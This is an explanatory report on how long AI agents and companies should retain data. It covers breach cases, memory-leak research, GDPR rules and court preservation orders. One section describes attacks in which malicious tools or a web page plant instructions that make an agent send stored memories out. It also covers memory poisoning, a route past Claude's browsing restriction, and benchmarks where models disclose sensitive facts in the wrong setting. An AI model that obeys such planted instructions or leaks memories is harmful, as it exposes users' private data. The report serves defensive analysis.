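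For a few months, the incident also seemed to strongly support deleting diagnostic files. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (September 2023) traced the leak to a crash dump, a snapshot that a program saves when it fails. A signing system had crashed in April 2021, and a software fault had supposedly left the key in the snapshot. Staff then moved the file to a debugging system on the corporate network, where the group could reach it through an engineer's account.

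Microsoft corrected this account on March 12, 2024, because it had not found any crash dump containing the key. Its leading hypothesis is still that operational errors let the key leave the secure environment and that the group found it in a debugging system. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that Microsoft does not know how or when the group got the key. The incident is therefore not evidence that deleting crash dumps sooner would have made a difference.

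There is better evidence that the group wanted internal documentation. In 2021 it read documents on Microsoft's SharePoint sites, and Microsoft judged that the group was looking for information about identity systems and the management of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. A time limit would probably have left most of these documents in place, since engineers need current documentation for systems that are still running. It would probably also leave the billing server map in the invented IT agent's memory, because the company would need the map for as long as a thief could use it.

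### When short retention hurts the defenders

Short log retention hindered Microsoft's investigation of the 2023 email intrusion. Because of its retention policies, the company had no records showing the theft of the key used in the attack. The intrusion may also have begun before the official start date of May 15, since Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days.

The State Department discovered the intrusion because it paid for a premium service that logged access to individual mailboxes. The Commerce Department did not have this service, so when Microsoft told it about the break-in, it could not look back at what the intruders had done. At Okta, staff missed the suspicious downloads for 14 days, then found them in the logs after BeyondTrust supplied an internet address the intruder had used. Without those logs, Okta could not have worked out which 134 customers to warn.

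A single short retention limit for everything would delete this evidence along with the sensitive data. Separate limits avoid the problem, because a log can record who opened a mailbox, and when, without copying the emails. An agent's operator could likewise delete a memory but keep the record of who read or changed it for longer.

### Which records a time limit protects

| Case | What the intruder took | Plausible time limit | Likely effect |
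|---|---|---|---|
| Free Mobile | Subscriber contracts | Ten years for accounting data, less for the rest | Fewer former subscribers exposed |
| Mobius | A leftover copy of user data | End of the contract | No Deezer data left to steal, if the rule had covered the copy |
| Blackbaud | Databases and backups | The company's own policy | Fewer people exposed, number unknown |
| Okta | Tokens in new uploads | Closing of the support case | Almost none on the stolen sessions |
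| Storm-0558 | A signing key | Planned retirement in March 2021 | Old key useless, though a newer one might have worked |

Retention limits help most against bulk theft, where the damage grows with the number of people whose data is stored and many of those people left long ago. They help little when an intruder can use a stolen secret within minutes. If an engineer pastes a service account token into a chat with the IT agent, a 30-day limit on memories still leaves an intruder up to 30 days to find it. Keeping the token out of memory and having it expire quickly is safer.

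In four of the five cases, the organization already had a limit or was working on one. Free Mobile was still introducing its deletion system, Mobius ignored a duty to delete, Blackbaud did not enforce its policy, and Microsoft postponed retiring the key. A stricter written policy would not have helped at these companies unless someone had checked that the deletions took place.

### Why these cases can't show how often deletion helps

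All five answers assume that the intruder would have behaved the same way with less to steal, which may be wrong. Blackbaud's intruder was inside the network for more than three months and might have spent that time on other systems if there had been fewer old backups to find. The answers also assume that deletion would have been complete.

The sample is biased too. These breaches are well documented because they were large or embarrassing, and the three bulk thefts became retention cases because regulators found old data. A company that loses little because it had already deleted most of its records is unlikely to get the same attention. Adding similar cases would not correct this bias. In *T’Mobile*, a blog post from Princeton's research center CITP, a former T-Mobile customer describes being caught up in a breach more than five years after leaving the company. That case fits the pattern,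 but it also came to light because old data was exposed.

No statistical study appears to have measured how retention affects the size or cost of breaches. The closest evidence is a simulation by the risk analysis company RiskLens, which Security Boulevard (2023) describes. It uses industry data on breaches and insurance claims to estimate how a change in retention policy would alter the risk for a typical North American organization with 500 to 1,000 employees. The result depends on assumptions about how losses grow with the number of records, and the simulation does not follow any real company before and after a policy change.

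The data for a study of this question are poor. *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* (2026), which analyzes 13 years of identity theft, relies partly on a breach database in which many incidents have a record count of zero or no count. The researchers had to fill the gaps from health department reports and state filings. Nearly 74% of identity theft victims did not know how thieves had obtained their data, which makes it hard to trace the harm to any breach, let alone to records that a company should have deleted. A study would also have to separate the effect of deletion from that of general competence, since companies that delete data on time probably also install security updates on time.

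Regulators could publish some of the missing data. The CNIL knew the age of Free Mobile's old contracts. If it had published how many of them the attacker reached, anyone could calculate how many people a five-year or ten-year limit would have protected.

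## How can memory leak without a break-in?

The thefts described so far began with unauthorized access to a computer, database or account. An agent can also leak memories while working normally, because it reads them and uses them in answers, emails and calls to other software. Someone can ask it questions that draw out other people's records, or a malicious tool or web page can get it to send memories to an outsider. Both are extraction attacks, which get an agent to reveal stored memories through its ordinary inputs and tools. An agent can also leak memories by accident, by including a true fact in a message to the wrong person.

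### Questions that draw out other people's records

Some agents save past requests along with their solutions and reuse them as examples. When a new request arrives, the software finds the most similar old ones and adds them to the model's prompt. If all users share one store, the examples may come from someone else's requests, and the person making the new request can try to get the agent to repeat them.

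In *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025), Wang, He and colleagues tested MEXTRA, an attack that extracts past queries from an agent's memory. The attacker has only "black-box" access, so they can type requests and read the replies like any other user but can't see the agent's code or memory. The targets were two research agents: EHRAgent, which answers questions about electronic health records by writing code, and RAP, which shops in a simulated online store. Each had 200 past queries in memory. With 30 attack prompts, MEXTRA recovered 50 of the 200 from EHRAgent and 26 from RAP.

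Those records made up a quarter of one store and 13% of the other, and extracting them took very little effort. The health agent added four old queries to each prompt, so 30 prompts could have retrieved at most 120. The shopping agent added three, so its limit was 90. The attack fell well short of both limits, mostly because different prompts kept retrieving the same records.

The attack recovered more queries when the store was larger and when the agent retrieved more records per request. Both findings are reasons to store fewer records and retrieve fewer at a time. However, halving a store may not halve the leak, because an attacker with 30 prompts may take fewer records from a smaller store but a larger share of it.

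*ADAM* (2026), by Lyu and colleagues, describes an adaptive attack that estimates from the agent's answers what kinds of records the store contains, then chooses the questions likely to reveal the most. The paper reports success rates of up to 100%, but Lin and colleagues explain that this rate is the share of attempts that recovered at least one record the attacker had not seen before. Suppose a store has 1,000 records and an attacker asks ten questions, each of which reveals one new record. The success rate is 100%, although the attacker has only 1% of the store. Another attacker who asks 100 questions and gets four new records from half of them has a success rate of 50% but obtains 200 records. To judge the damage, an operator would also need to know the number of questions and the share of the store recovered.

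Separating records is the most effective defense against this kind of attack. If the search covers only the asker's own records, no wording of the question can retrieve anyone else's. But some agents, such as Azure SRE Agent, deliberately use a shared store so that one engineer's fix helps the next. With the invented IT agent, a contractor allowed to ask about certificates could also ask about backups and learn that nobody watches them at weekends. To prevent this, the company would have to divide the store by task or role as well as by company.

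Retrieving fewer records per request and limiting the number of requests both slow an attacker down, and the operator can notice a burst of odd questions. When agents are linked, an attacker may be able to reach a memory through a different agent from the one that holds it. *Topology Matters* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) recommends having few connections between agents and keeping the agent with the sensitive memories as far as possible from a potential attacker.

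### Tools that get the agent to send memories out

OpenAI, Anthropic and mem0 all tie each user's memories to an identifier that other users can't reach. According to *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), this separation has stopped attacks such as MEXTRA but has also led people to assume that separate stores can't leak.

Memories can leak even when each user's store is kept separate, because separation only controls whose memories the agent may read. When Bob asks his agent for help, it searches Bob's store with Bob's permission, so no access rule blocks the search. The agent then calls an outside tool and fills in the details the tool asks for, some of which may come from memory. To book a medical appointment, for example, it might send Bob's stored diagnosis to the clinic's software. If an attacker controls the tool, the attacker receives whatever the agent sends without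 having to break into Bob's store.

The attacker in Gao and colleagues' experiments is a developer who publishes a tool, waits for people to connect it to their agents and then changes what it returns. The tool's replies then contain instructions for the agent as well as the expected data. The replies also affect which memories the agent retrieves, since many agents search their memory using the text they have just received.

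The researchers filled a store with 200 records from a public collection of medical consultations and tested three situations. The figures are for an agent running GPT-5-mini.

| Situation | Times the user's requests called the tool | Share of the store recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses the tool constantly, as it might a search engine | 200 | 80.0% |
| The agent uses it now and then, and the user carries on in the same session | 20 | 47.0% |
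| The agent uses it once, and the user then starts new sessions | 1 | 76.5% |

One use of the tool exposed more of the store than 20 uses did because, in the single-use test, the tool got the agent to save an instruction in its long-term memory. The user's later questions kept bringing that instruction back. Planting false facts or instructions in memory so that they affect later sessions is called memory poisoning. When the instruction stayed only in the current session, a single use exposed 14.0% of the store.

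The single-use figure depends on favorable conditions, because the user asked 200 more questions that all related to the topic under which the tool had stored its instruction. With questions on less similar topics, the attack recovered 42.0%. Still, the comparison shows that long retention can do harm in two ways, because the store keeps both the records the attacker wants and the instruction that sends them out.

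A user might notice the attack because some requests don't get a proper answer. In the constant-use test, GPT-5-mini failed to properly answer nearly four in ten requests. The attack was far less noticeable with Gemini 2.5 Pro in the single-use test, where the model properly answered 98% of requests.

Gao and colleagues also set up agents on two commercial platforms, Dify and Coze, with mem0 as the memory and the same medical records. Their attack recovered between 29.5% and 67.5% of the store. The paper describes most of these results as above 50%, but only three of the six were. The attack works outside a laboratory setup, though less reliably.

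The models in these tests are no longer the newest. *Is it my preference?* (October 2026) tests six more recent models against a different attack, which reaches an agent's memory through social interaction. Two older attacks never extracted private data from the two GPT-5.6 models tested. The new attack succeeded 50% and 57% of the time on those models, and up to 74% on others. A model that resists every known attack may therefore still be vulnerable to a new one.

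### Which controls limit these leaks?

Retrieving fewer memories at a time helps somewhat. In the test with constant use, Gao and colleagues recovered about 60% of the store when the agent retrieved two records per search and 90.5% when it retrieved six. But a tool that the agent calls repeatedly can still collect a store two records at a time. A memory system that filters its searches and summarizes old records did a little better. Gao and colleagues recovered 55.0% of its store, and the stolen text matched the originals less exactly.

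The researchers tested two defenses that rely on a language model's judgment. Adding an instruction not to transmit private data cut the recovery rate from 80.0% to 32.5%. Having a second model check the tool's replies for hidden instructions cut the rate to 54.0%. Both defenses are worth having, but an attacker can keep rewording the attack until it gets past them.

Gao and colleagues therefore recommend a limit in the software around the model. The platform would label records by sensitivity and let each tool receive only the kinds it needs. A weather service could get only a city and a date, no matter how the agent responded to the service's instructions. They did not test this, and its success would depend on accurate labels. A free-text note that mentions a diagnosis and a travel plan in one sentence is hard to label correctly, and some tools, such as email, need to handle almost any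 kind of information.

Keeping less in memory limits the damage whatever the attacker does. If the service account token never entered the IT agent's memory, no tool could collect it from there. The agent might still find the token elsewhere and send it, so its outgoing data also needs controls.

### The demonstration against Claude

In July 2026, a developer showed that a web page could make an assistant leak its memory, just as a malicious tool could. *The Memory Heist* (Paul, 2026) describes a test on the ordinary Claude assistant, with no experimental settings. Once a day, the software condenses recent conversations into a few paragraphs about the user, which it adds to every new conversation. Claude can also search the full history when needed.

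Paul built a page that looked like a coffee shop's website and asked Claude to visit it. The page gave Claude a false reason to identify its user, and Claude used its browsing tool to pass on the details. By the time Claude finished answering, Paul's server had recorded his full name, employer and hometown. Nothing in the conversation revealed this to the user. Even the hometown is sensitive, because it is a common answer to the security questions companies use to check a caller's identity.

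Paul considers the memory system itself secure and says the leak came from combining it with a web browser. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about this type of attack, says it requires private data, exposure to hostile instructions and a way to send data out. Of these three, a retention policy controls only the private data.

Anthropic had already restricted which web addresses Claude could open. This blocked Paul's first, simpler attempt, but Paul then found a gap in the rule. According to Willison, Anthropic paid no reward for the report because it said it had already found the problem internally, and it has since closed the gap by stopping the browsing tool from following links on the pages it fetches. The new rule works however convincing a page is, because it doesn't depend on Claude recognizing the trick, but it also reduces Claude's ability to browse on its own.

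A time limit would have done almost nothing here, because a name, an employer and a hometown stay correct for years, and most people would want a personal assistant to know them. Narrower retrieval might have helped more, since Claude didn't need a profile of its user to look at a coffee shop's website. But leaving out the profile would not be enough if a page could get Claude to search the user's history instead. A cautious operator could switch off both the profile and the history search for tasks on unfamiliar websites.

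One person ran this test on one account, so it shows that the attack was possible but not how often it would work on other people.

### A shared pool that returns the wrong person's entry

An agent can mix up its users' information without being attacked. In the MemLeak study, which Lin and colleagues review, Mudgal and colleagues (2026) traced leaks between users to pooled retrieval. The software stores everyone's memories together and returns the entries closest in meaning to the request. If two customers ask about a late refund, their entries will be very similar, so one may get an answer based on the other's order.

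In tests with invented users, Mudgal and colleagues found three places to block such leaks. The operator can give each user a separate store, filter the search by owner, or check who owns each entry before it reaches the model. All three keep users' memories separate, and any one of them can work. Storing fewer entries would leave fewer to mix up, but a mistake could still happen with just two similar customers.

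Retrieving someone else's entry doesn't always lead to a leak. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) includes a simulation of a shop's customer service with 53 customers and notes from 910 earlier sessions. In 86 of 115 tasks, the five notes the software retrieved included another customer's record. Yet the agent accessed another customer's data in only one task, the same number as without memory. The paper warns that this doesn't prove memory is safe in such a shop. The retrieved records put other customers' private details in the model's context, and an attacker like the one in the MEXTRA study could have asked for them.

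### The right person's fact in the wrong setting

An agent can also leak information when it serves one user from that user's own memory store. It can mention the engineer's medical appointment to the manager who arranges the shifts, but should leave it out of a note telling a software supplier why a repair is late, even though the agent might reasonably see it as part of the explanation.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains the difference. It holds that a disclosure violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting where it happens, so no fact is simply private or public. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) is a test based on this theory. It uses ten invented people with an average of 147 personal facts each, on subjects such as health, money, housing and relationships. A model received all of one person's facts and wrote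 a message to carry out a task, such as applying to a loan officer for a bank loan. Each person had about 45 tasks, and the same fact could be necessary for one task and inappropriate to share in another.

The researchers measured *completeness*, the average share of the necessary facts that the model included. They also measured the *violation rate*, the share of sensitive facts that the model revealed at least once in a setting where it should have withheld them, across all tasks and five attempts at each.

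| Model | Violation rate | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

GPT-5's result is the share of sensitive facts that it revealed in a wrong setting at least once, not the share of its messages that leaked something. That share was 0.1% after one task, 9.6% after 40, and 25.1% when the researchers ran each task five times. Small risks add up because a fact needs to leak only once. If a model reveals a fact with probability *p* each time, the chance of at least one leak in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 5%, the chance is about 23% after five attempts. A persistent agent that writes messages every day for years makes far more than five attempts.

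The models were better at choosing the right subject than the right details. When GPT-5 wrote to a financial aid office, it included 81.7% of the financial facts the office needed, but it also revealed 14.3% of those the office didn't need. Telling the models to be careful about privacy didn't solve the problem, since they tended to share either everything or nothing.

The most useful finding for a retention policy is that violations rose as the researchers gave the models more facts. This supports narrower retrieval just as much as a smaller store, because the models saw every stored fact for every task, while many real agents search for a few relevant ones. Leaving out health records when the agent writes to a landlord would prevent some of these leaks. Narrower retrieval would help less with the financial aid letter, where the necessary and unnecessary facts were about the same subject.

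The exact percentages warrant some caution. GPT-5 played people with three different attitudes to privacy and decided which facts were appropriate for each task, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. The remaining cases are fairly clear, but the labels may favor GPT-5 when it is one of the models tested. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) uses a different benchmark for its main experiments, partly because the public version of CIMemories is missing many labels, which makes results hard to reproduce.

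Training can reduce leaks a lot, but it can also make them more likely. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small Qwen model had a violation rate of about 26% after 48 tasks, and a new training method kept it below 5%. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that tuning a model to be more helpful can weaken its ability to tell necessary memories from inappropriate ones. In one example, a model mentions an inheritance dispute in a visa application. Operators therefore can't assume that a new version of a model will handle the same memories as discreetly as the old one.

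Ordinary conversation can add personal details to an agent's memory. In simulations by Kaneko and colleagues (2026), which Lin and colleagues also review, agents repeated or took for granted personal details about their users. The users' replies confirmed or added to those details, and the agents saved the replies. Making the agents mention personal details less often weakened this loop and kept much of the benefit of personalized answers.

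Separate stores can't prevent disclosures like the one in the visa application, because the fact, the store and the task all belong to the same user. An operator's remaining control is to check what goes out, for example by requiring the user to approve each email before the agent sends it. That works for a few important letters, but a user who has to approve dozens of routine messages a day will probably stop reading them closely.

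## What does the law require to be erased, and what to be kept?

Keeping less in an agent's memory reduces what it can leak, but an organization isn't entirely free to decide how much to keep. Data protection law limits how long it may hold information about people. Other laws and courts require it to keep certain records for months or years, and its own investigators need some records for that long too. The limit and the need to keep records can both apply to the same sentence in an agent's memory.

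### The rules on personal data

The main European law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), officially *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). It covers personal data, which is information about an identifiable living person. Most duties fall on the controller, the organization that decides why and how to use the data. For the invented IT agent, that is normally the company that runs it, even if a supplier stores the memories.

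| Provision | What it requires | Example for the IT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limitation, Article 5 | Collect data for specific purposes and don't reuse it in incompatible ways | A note saved to arrange a shift can't later help to rate the engineer |
| Data minimization, Article 5 | Hold only what the purpose needs | The agent may save that she is unavailable, but not why |
| Storage limitation, Article 5 | Keep data identifiable no longer than the purpose needs | The note goes once the shift is over |
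| Erasure, Article 17 | Delete data on request if certain grounds apply | The company has to find every entry about her |
| Protection by design and by default, Article 25 | Build these principles into the system and its default settings | New memories start with a time limit and few readers |
| Security, Article 32 | Protect data in proportion to the risk and test the protection | The company checks who can really open the store |

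None of these articles sets a fixed retention period. The limit depends on the purpose, so one system may keep a fact for a week and another for ten years. Storage limitation applies only while the data can identify someone, so a company can anonymize an entry instead of deleting it. Article 5 also requires the company to demonstrate that it complies, which is difficult if nobody has ever reviewed the memory store.

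Storage limitation applies even if nobody complains. Article 17 of the GDPR separately gives people the right to have their data erased on request on several grounds, for example when the company no longer needs the data or when the person withdraws the consent the company relied on. The company normally has a month to respond. It may refuse to the extent that it needs the data to meet a duty under EU or national law, or for legal claims.

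Article 25 of the GDPR comes closest to describing a memory product, because it requires default settings that limit how much data is collected, how extensively it is used, how long it is stored and how many people can access it. Microsoft promises that facts a user saves in Azure SRE Agent will stay available "forever". That would be a poor default for any fact about a person, especially since the whole team can see what is saved, and the customer, as the controller, would probably be responsible for it.

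Article 32 of the GDPR requires both suppliers and their customers to choose security measures, such as encryption, that suit the risk, and to test regularly whether those measures work.

### From a purpose to a period

Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe the law as a framework for data governance in *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2019). It encourages companies to plan how they will collect, use and destroy data. The engineer's medical appointment in the IT agent's store shows how such a plan can lead to an actual date:

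1. **Purpose.** The agent recorded the appointment to arrange a shift swap.
2. **Need.** For that it needs the engineer's name, the shift and the fact that she is unavailable. It doesn't need the reason.
3. **Period.** The swap matters until the shift is over, and perhaps until payroll closes for the month. The company might choose 45 days from the end of the shift.
4. **Review.** Once a year, someone checks whether the period still makes sense and whether old entries have really gone.
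5. **Erasure or anonymization.** The software deletes the entry, or keeps only a count of that month's swaps.

The second step provides most of the protection. A medical appointment probably counts as health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly than a work schedule, so leaving out the reason avoids the problem. Free text is hard to anonymize. If the software removes only the name, the note may still describe "the engineer who swapped the Sunday shift in March", and her colleagues will know who that was.

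Some records have two purposes that end at different times. A company may need a customer's invoice for a few weeks to handle the sale and for years afterwards to satisfy the tax authorities. The French regulator, the CNIL, deals with this in its 2020 guide to retention periods by dividing a record's life into phases. During active use, the staff who need the record for their daily work can open it. If a legal duty or a possible dispute justifies keeping it longer, the organization moves it to an "intermediate archive", where only a few people with a specific reason, such as the legal department, have access. When that reason ends as well, the organization deletes or anonymizes the record. (A small number of records go to permanent archives in the public interest.)

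The archive can be a separate system or a closed-off part of the same one. For an agent, the important step is removing the entry from its search index, because any memory the agent can retrieve is still in active use.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates Europe's national regulators, has published a French decision from December 2023 in which a company skipped this step. The company had set a retention limit of ten years from a customer's last transaction, after which it deactivated the account but left the data in its production database. According to the official who presented the case, the company had purged nothing since it started business in 2005 and still held 70,049 accounts that had been inactive for more than ten years. An agent that hides an expired memory from its user but keeps the text in its live store would make the same mistake.

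### Penalties where nobody broke in

Regulators can punish excessive retention before any data leaks. The CNIL investigated the chat platform Discord on its own initiative, according to the EDPB's *The French SA fines DISCORD EUR 800.000* (2023). Discord had no written retention policy. According to CPO Magazine, the CNIL found some 2.4 million French Discord accounts that had been unused for three years or longer, and another 58,000 unused for more than five.

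The €800,000 fine of November 2022 covered five breaches, including weak security and poor default settings, so it doesn't show how large a fine for excessive retention alone would be. The law firm Fox Rothschild (2022) summarizes the outcome as meaning that retention for two years after the last activity is reasonable, but three or five years is not. This rough limit is useful for anyone who runs chat accounts, but it offers little guidance on how long an IT agent may remember who fixed a certificate.

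Berlin's data protection commissioner inspected the archive of Deutsche Wohnen, a large German landlord, in June 2017 and found that the company had no way to delete records it no longer needed. The archive held tenants' pay slips, bank statements, tax records and health insurance data, some of them years old. The company still had not cleaned it up by a second inspection in March 2019, and the commissioner fined the company about €14.5 million that October. The commissioner had found no evidence of improper access to the data, and counted this in the company's favor.

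A Berlin court dismissed the case on procedural grounds in 2021 because the commissioner had not tied the offense to a particular manager. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that regulators can fine a company directly, without identifying a responsible person, but only if the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The case then returned to the German courts with the fine still unsettled, so its size is weak evidence of what a company would pay. The commissioner's complaint about the archive's design is more relevant to agents, because a company using a memory product that can't delete one person's entries is in much the same position as Deutsche Wohnen.

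The case against Amazon concerned derived data as well as original recordings. In May 2023 the FTC and the US Justice Department alleged that the company kept children's voice recordings from its Alexa assistant indefinitely by default. They said that when parents asked for deletion, Amazon removed the recordings but did not delete the transcripts from all its databases. The complaint relied on US rules that let companies keep children's data only as long as reasonably necessary. Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay a $25 million penalty and delete certain recordings and inactive child profiles.

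A transcript is a simple kind of derived memory. An agent that deletes a conversation but keeps the facts it extracted would likewise leave the deletion incomplete, and those facts are shorter and easier to search than the conversation.

### Regulators' first statements about agents

No published penalty appears to concern an AI agent's persistent memory. Regulators have started to explain how they think existing rules apply, but mostly in non-binding documents.

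The most detailed discussion comes from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which published a report on agentic AI on January 8, 2026 (Lewis Silkin, 2026). The ICO presents the report as "early thoughts", and Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, notes that it explicitly isn't guidance or a statement of formal regulatory expectations. The UK's version of the GDPR contains the same principles as the EU's, so the report's reasoning carries over to the EU fairly well.

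The risk chapter, *Data protection and privacy risks*, warns organizations against defining an agent's purposes so broadly that they cover anything it might do, and against giving it access to information just because it might be useful later. The second warning conflicts with the usual reason for building a persistent memory, which is that nobody knows in advance which facts will help. Some of the companies and experts the ICO consulted wanted users to open up access gradually as an agent proved reliable, while others thought agents need a lot of context from the beginning to perform well.

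The ICO also points out that agents create personal information as well as collect it, because they quickly draw many new conclusions about people. The same rules on minimization, storage and security apply to these conclusions. An error in memory can affect many later decisions, and the ICO notes that fixing it may only require resetting a preference or may require changing the model. In one of its examples, a letting agency's system judges a tenant using incorrect information. The agency might struggle to find the original error if the agent had gathered data from many sources and drawn further conclusions from it. Slaughter and May, another law firm, highlights the report's warning that a large concentration of personal data may attract attackers.

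The Council of Europe, a 46-country organization separate from the EU, has drafted more specific advice. *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (Rijo, 2026) describes the August draft, which lists memory functions with indefinite retention among the risks of deployment. The draft recommends an inventory of every model, tool, memory store and data flow, and separate permissions for reading data and for changing, sending or deleting it. Without such an inventory, an operator can't answer an erasure request reliably. The draft interprets an existing treaty and creates no new duties. The committee planned to adopt the draft in November 2026.

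Spain's AEPD gave users shorter advice in October, telling them not to grant agents permanent authorizations and to review the agent's memory and history, according to Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026). This helps people with an assistant on their own phone, but not those whose details are in someone else's agent.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission raised this problem on December 4 in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026). When a user connects an agent to an email account, the agent can read messages from people who don't know it exists. Several companies had planned to train models on private messages obtained this way, and the Commission secured commitments that they would not. The statement concerns training and sets no limit on how long an agent may keep what these people wrote. They may well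 have a right to erasure, but they are unlikely to know that an agent holds anything they could ask to have erased.

There is still little European guidance on agent memory itself. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft from July, covers the collection of training data. Some of its suggestions would also work when an agent writes a memory, such as defining precisely what to collect, filtering out certain categories and recording the date.

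The GDPR may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus package, which would have narrowed the definition of personal data. Information would not have counted as personal for an organization that had no realistic way to identify the person, even if another organization could. The GDPR might then not have applied to a memory supplier that saw only employee numbers. The member states rejected this part. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their negotiating position on October 21. The position keeps the current definition, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. It would add wording on pseudonymization, a technique that makes data harder to link to a person, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The member states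 still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

### A server map is mostly outside the GDPR

Most of what an intruder would want from the IT agent's memory isn't personal data. The map of the billing servers describes machines, the note that nobody monitors the backups at weekends describes a gap in a schedule, and the token belongs to a service account. Storage limitation doesn't apply to any of these, so the principle wouldn't stop the company from keeping the map for twenty years.

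A small detail, such as the host name "maria-laptop" or an administrator's login name, will usually bring an entry under the GDPR. Article 32 can also matter indirectly, because the billing servers hold customers' data. A regulator looking into a theft from those servers could reasonably ask why everyone in the company could see a map of the route to them. That question would concern the security of the customer data, though, and the GDPR would still set no maximum age for the map.

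Much environment knowledge, then, falls outside the GDPR's limits on retention, but a company can still apply the same method to it. It would be sensible to give a server map a purpose, a retention period and a review date, as it would a customer record, although the company won't be fined under the GDPR merely for keeping the map too long.

Security standards partly fill this gap because they cover information of every kind:

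- ISO/IEC 27001, the main international standard for managing information security, has included a control since 2022 that calls for deleting information once it is no longer required.
- SP 800-53, a catalogue of controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes one on refreshing information or creating it on demand and then deleting it. NIST's explanation is that information kept longer than necessary becomes a more attractive target.
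- SOC 2, an audit standard that many software suppliers follow, has a criterion on disposing of confidential information. The Art of Service, a compliance publisher, lists it among 58 controls in other frameworks that overlap with the GDPR's right to erasure.

The NIST control fits an IT agent well. An agent that can remap the network in a few minutes may not need to store the map, though each remapping takes time and needs broad access to the network.

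These standards usually bind a company through contracts and audits instead of fines, and they let the company set the retention periods. They can also require it to keep some records. The payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, requires companies that handle card data to maintain an accurate network diagram. If the billing servers process cards, the company needs that diagram, but it can keep it in a controlled document store, with no copy in the agent's memory.

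### Duties to keep logs

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs must help identify risks and monitor how the system works. The system's provider and the organization that uses it must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. EU or national law, in particular data protection law, can set a different period.

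These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In 2026, the Council and Parliament both supported delaying the duties to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The exact date matters little to a company that designs its log store from the start to keep logs for six months.

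Many IT agents will not be high-risk under the Act. The invented agent could qualify if the company used it to evaluate staff or assign them work based on their behavior, or if it served as a safety component in critical infrastructure. Even then, the Act requires a record of relevant events, not a copy of everything the agent remembers.

Incident investigators often need logs that go back more than six months. Microsoft kept logs for only 30 days, so it could not tell when the 2023 email intrusion began, and the intruder at Blackbaud went unnoticed for more than three months. PCI DSS requires organizations to keep audit logs for a year, with the latest three months ready for immediate analysis. In 2021, the White House budget office set a stricter target for US federal agencies, telling them to keep most logs searchable for 12 months and in slower storage for another 18.

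### The preservation order against OpenAI

A court can also suspend deletion. In December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that they had trained AI models on its articles without permission. Other publishers brought similar claims, and a federal court in New York handles the cases together. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence that it had reproduced their work, but OpenAI normally erased a conversation within 30 days after a user deleted it. The publishers argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete their chats.

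On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, and store them separately, until the court decided otherwise. The order applied even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it. According to OpenAI, it affected the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as developers using its API under normal terms. Enterprise and education customers were exempt. So were developers with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI doesn't store their prompts and answers.

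OpenAI objected that the order was far too broad and forced it to break its privacy commitments, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in late June. A ChatGPT user had asked to join the case to protect users' privacy, but Judge Wang refused. OpenAI said it stored the data in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could access.

The duty to preserve new chats ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement between the parties that Judge Wang approved in October. OpenAI returned to its normal deletion practice, but it had to retain the logs it had already set aside and keep preserving data from accounts that the publishers had flagged. A chat that a user deleted in June 2025 might therefore still have existed at the end of the year.

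The publishers also wanted to read some of the logs. In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Judge Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The sample covered December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order. Those chats were available mainly because OpenAI ordinarily keeps a conversation until the user deletes it.

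The law can therefore override a deletion promise, so a company can't safely tell users that deleted memories will always disappear on schedule. Its strongest protection is to hold little data that it could be ordered to preserve. The zero-retention customers kept their privacy without having to argue for it, and the 20 million conversations would have been far fewer if old chats had expired by default. The company has to set such limits before a dispute arises, because starting to delete relevant evidence afterwards can bring penalties.

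The American court's order does not by itself justify refusing to erase European users' chats, because Article 17's exception for legal duties covers only duties under EU or member state law. OpenAI could cite the exception for legal claims, but that covers only data it needs for those claims, and most of the preserved chats presumably had nothing to do with newspapers.

### Logs that don't undo deletion

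Logging what happened to a memory, but not what it contained, avoids much of the conflict. Each log entry might give the time, the memory's reference number, the action (write, read, change or delete), the person or program that took it, and the source of the content. After the engineer has the memory of her appointment erased, the log would show that the agent saved memory 4,182 in March and deleted it in April, but not that the memory concerned a doctor.

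If a log copies the text of each memory, the text remains after the memory is deleted. This can happen by accident, because developers often log full prompts to find faults, and those prompts contain whatever the agent retrieved. Replacing the text with a hash, a short code computed from it, isn't always enough. If the text is a four-digit door code, anyone with the log could compute the hash of every possible code and see which one matches.

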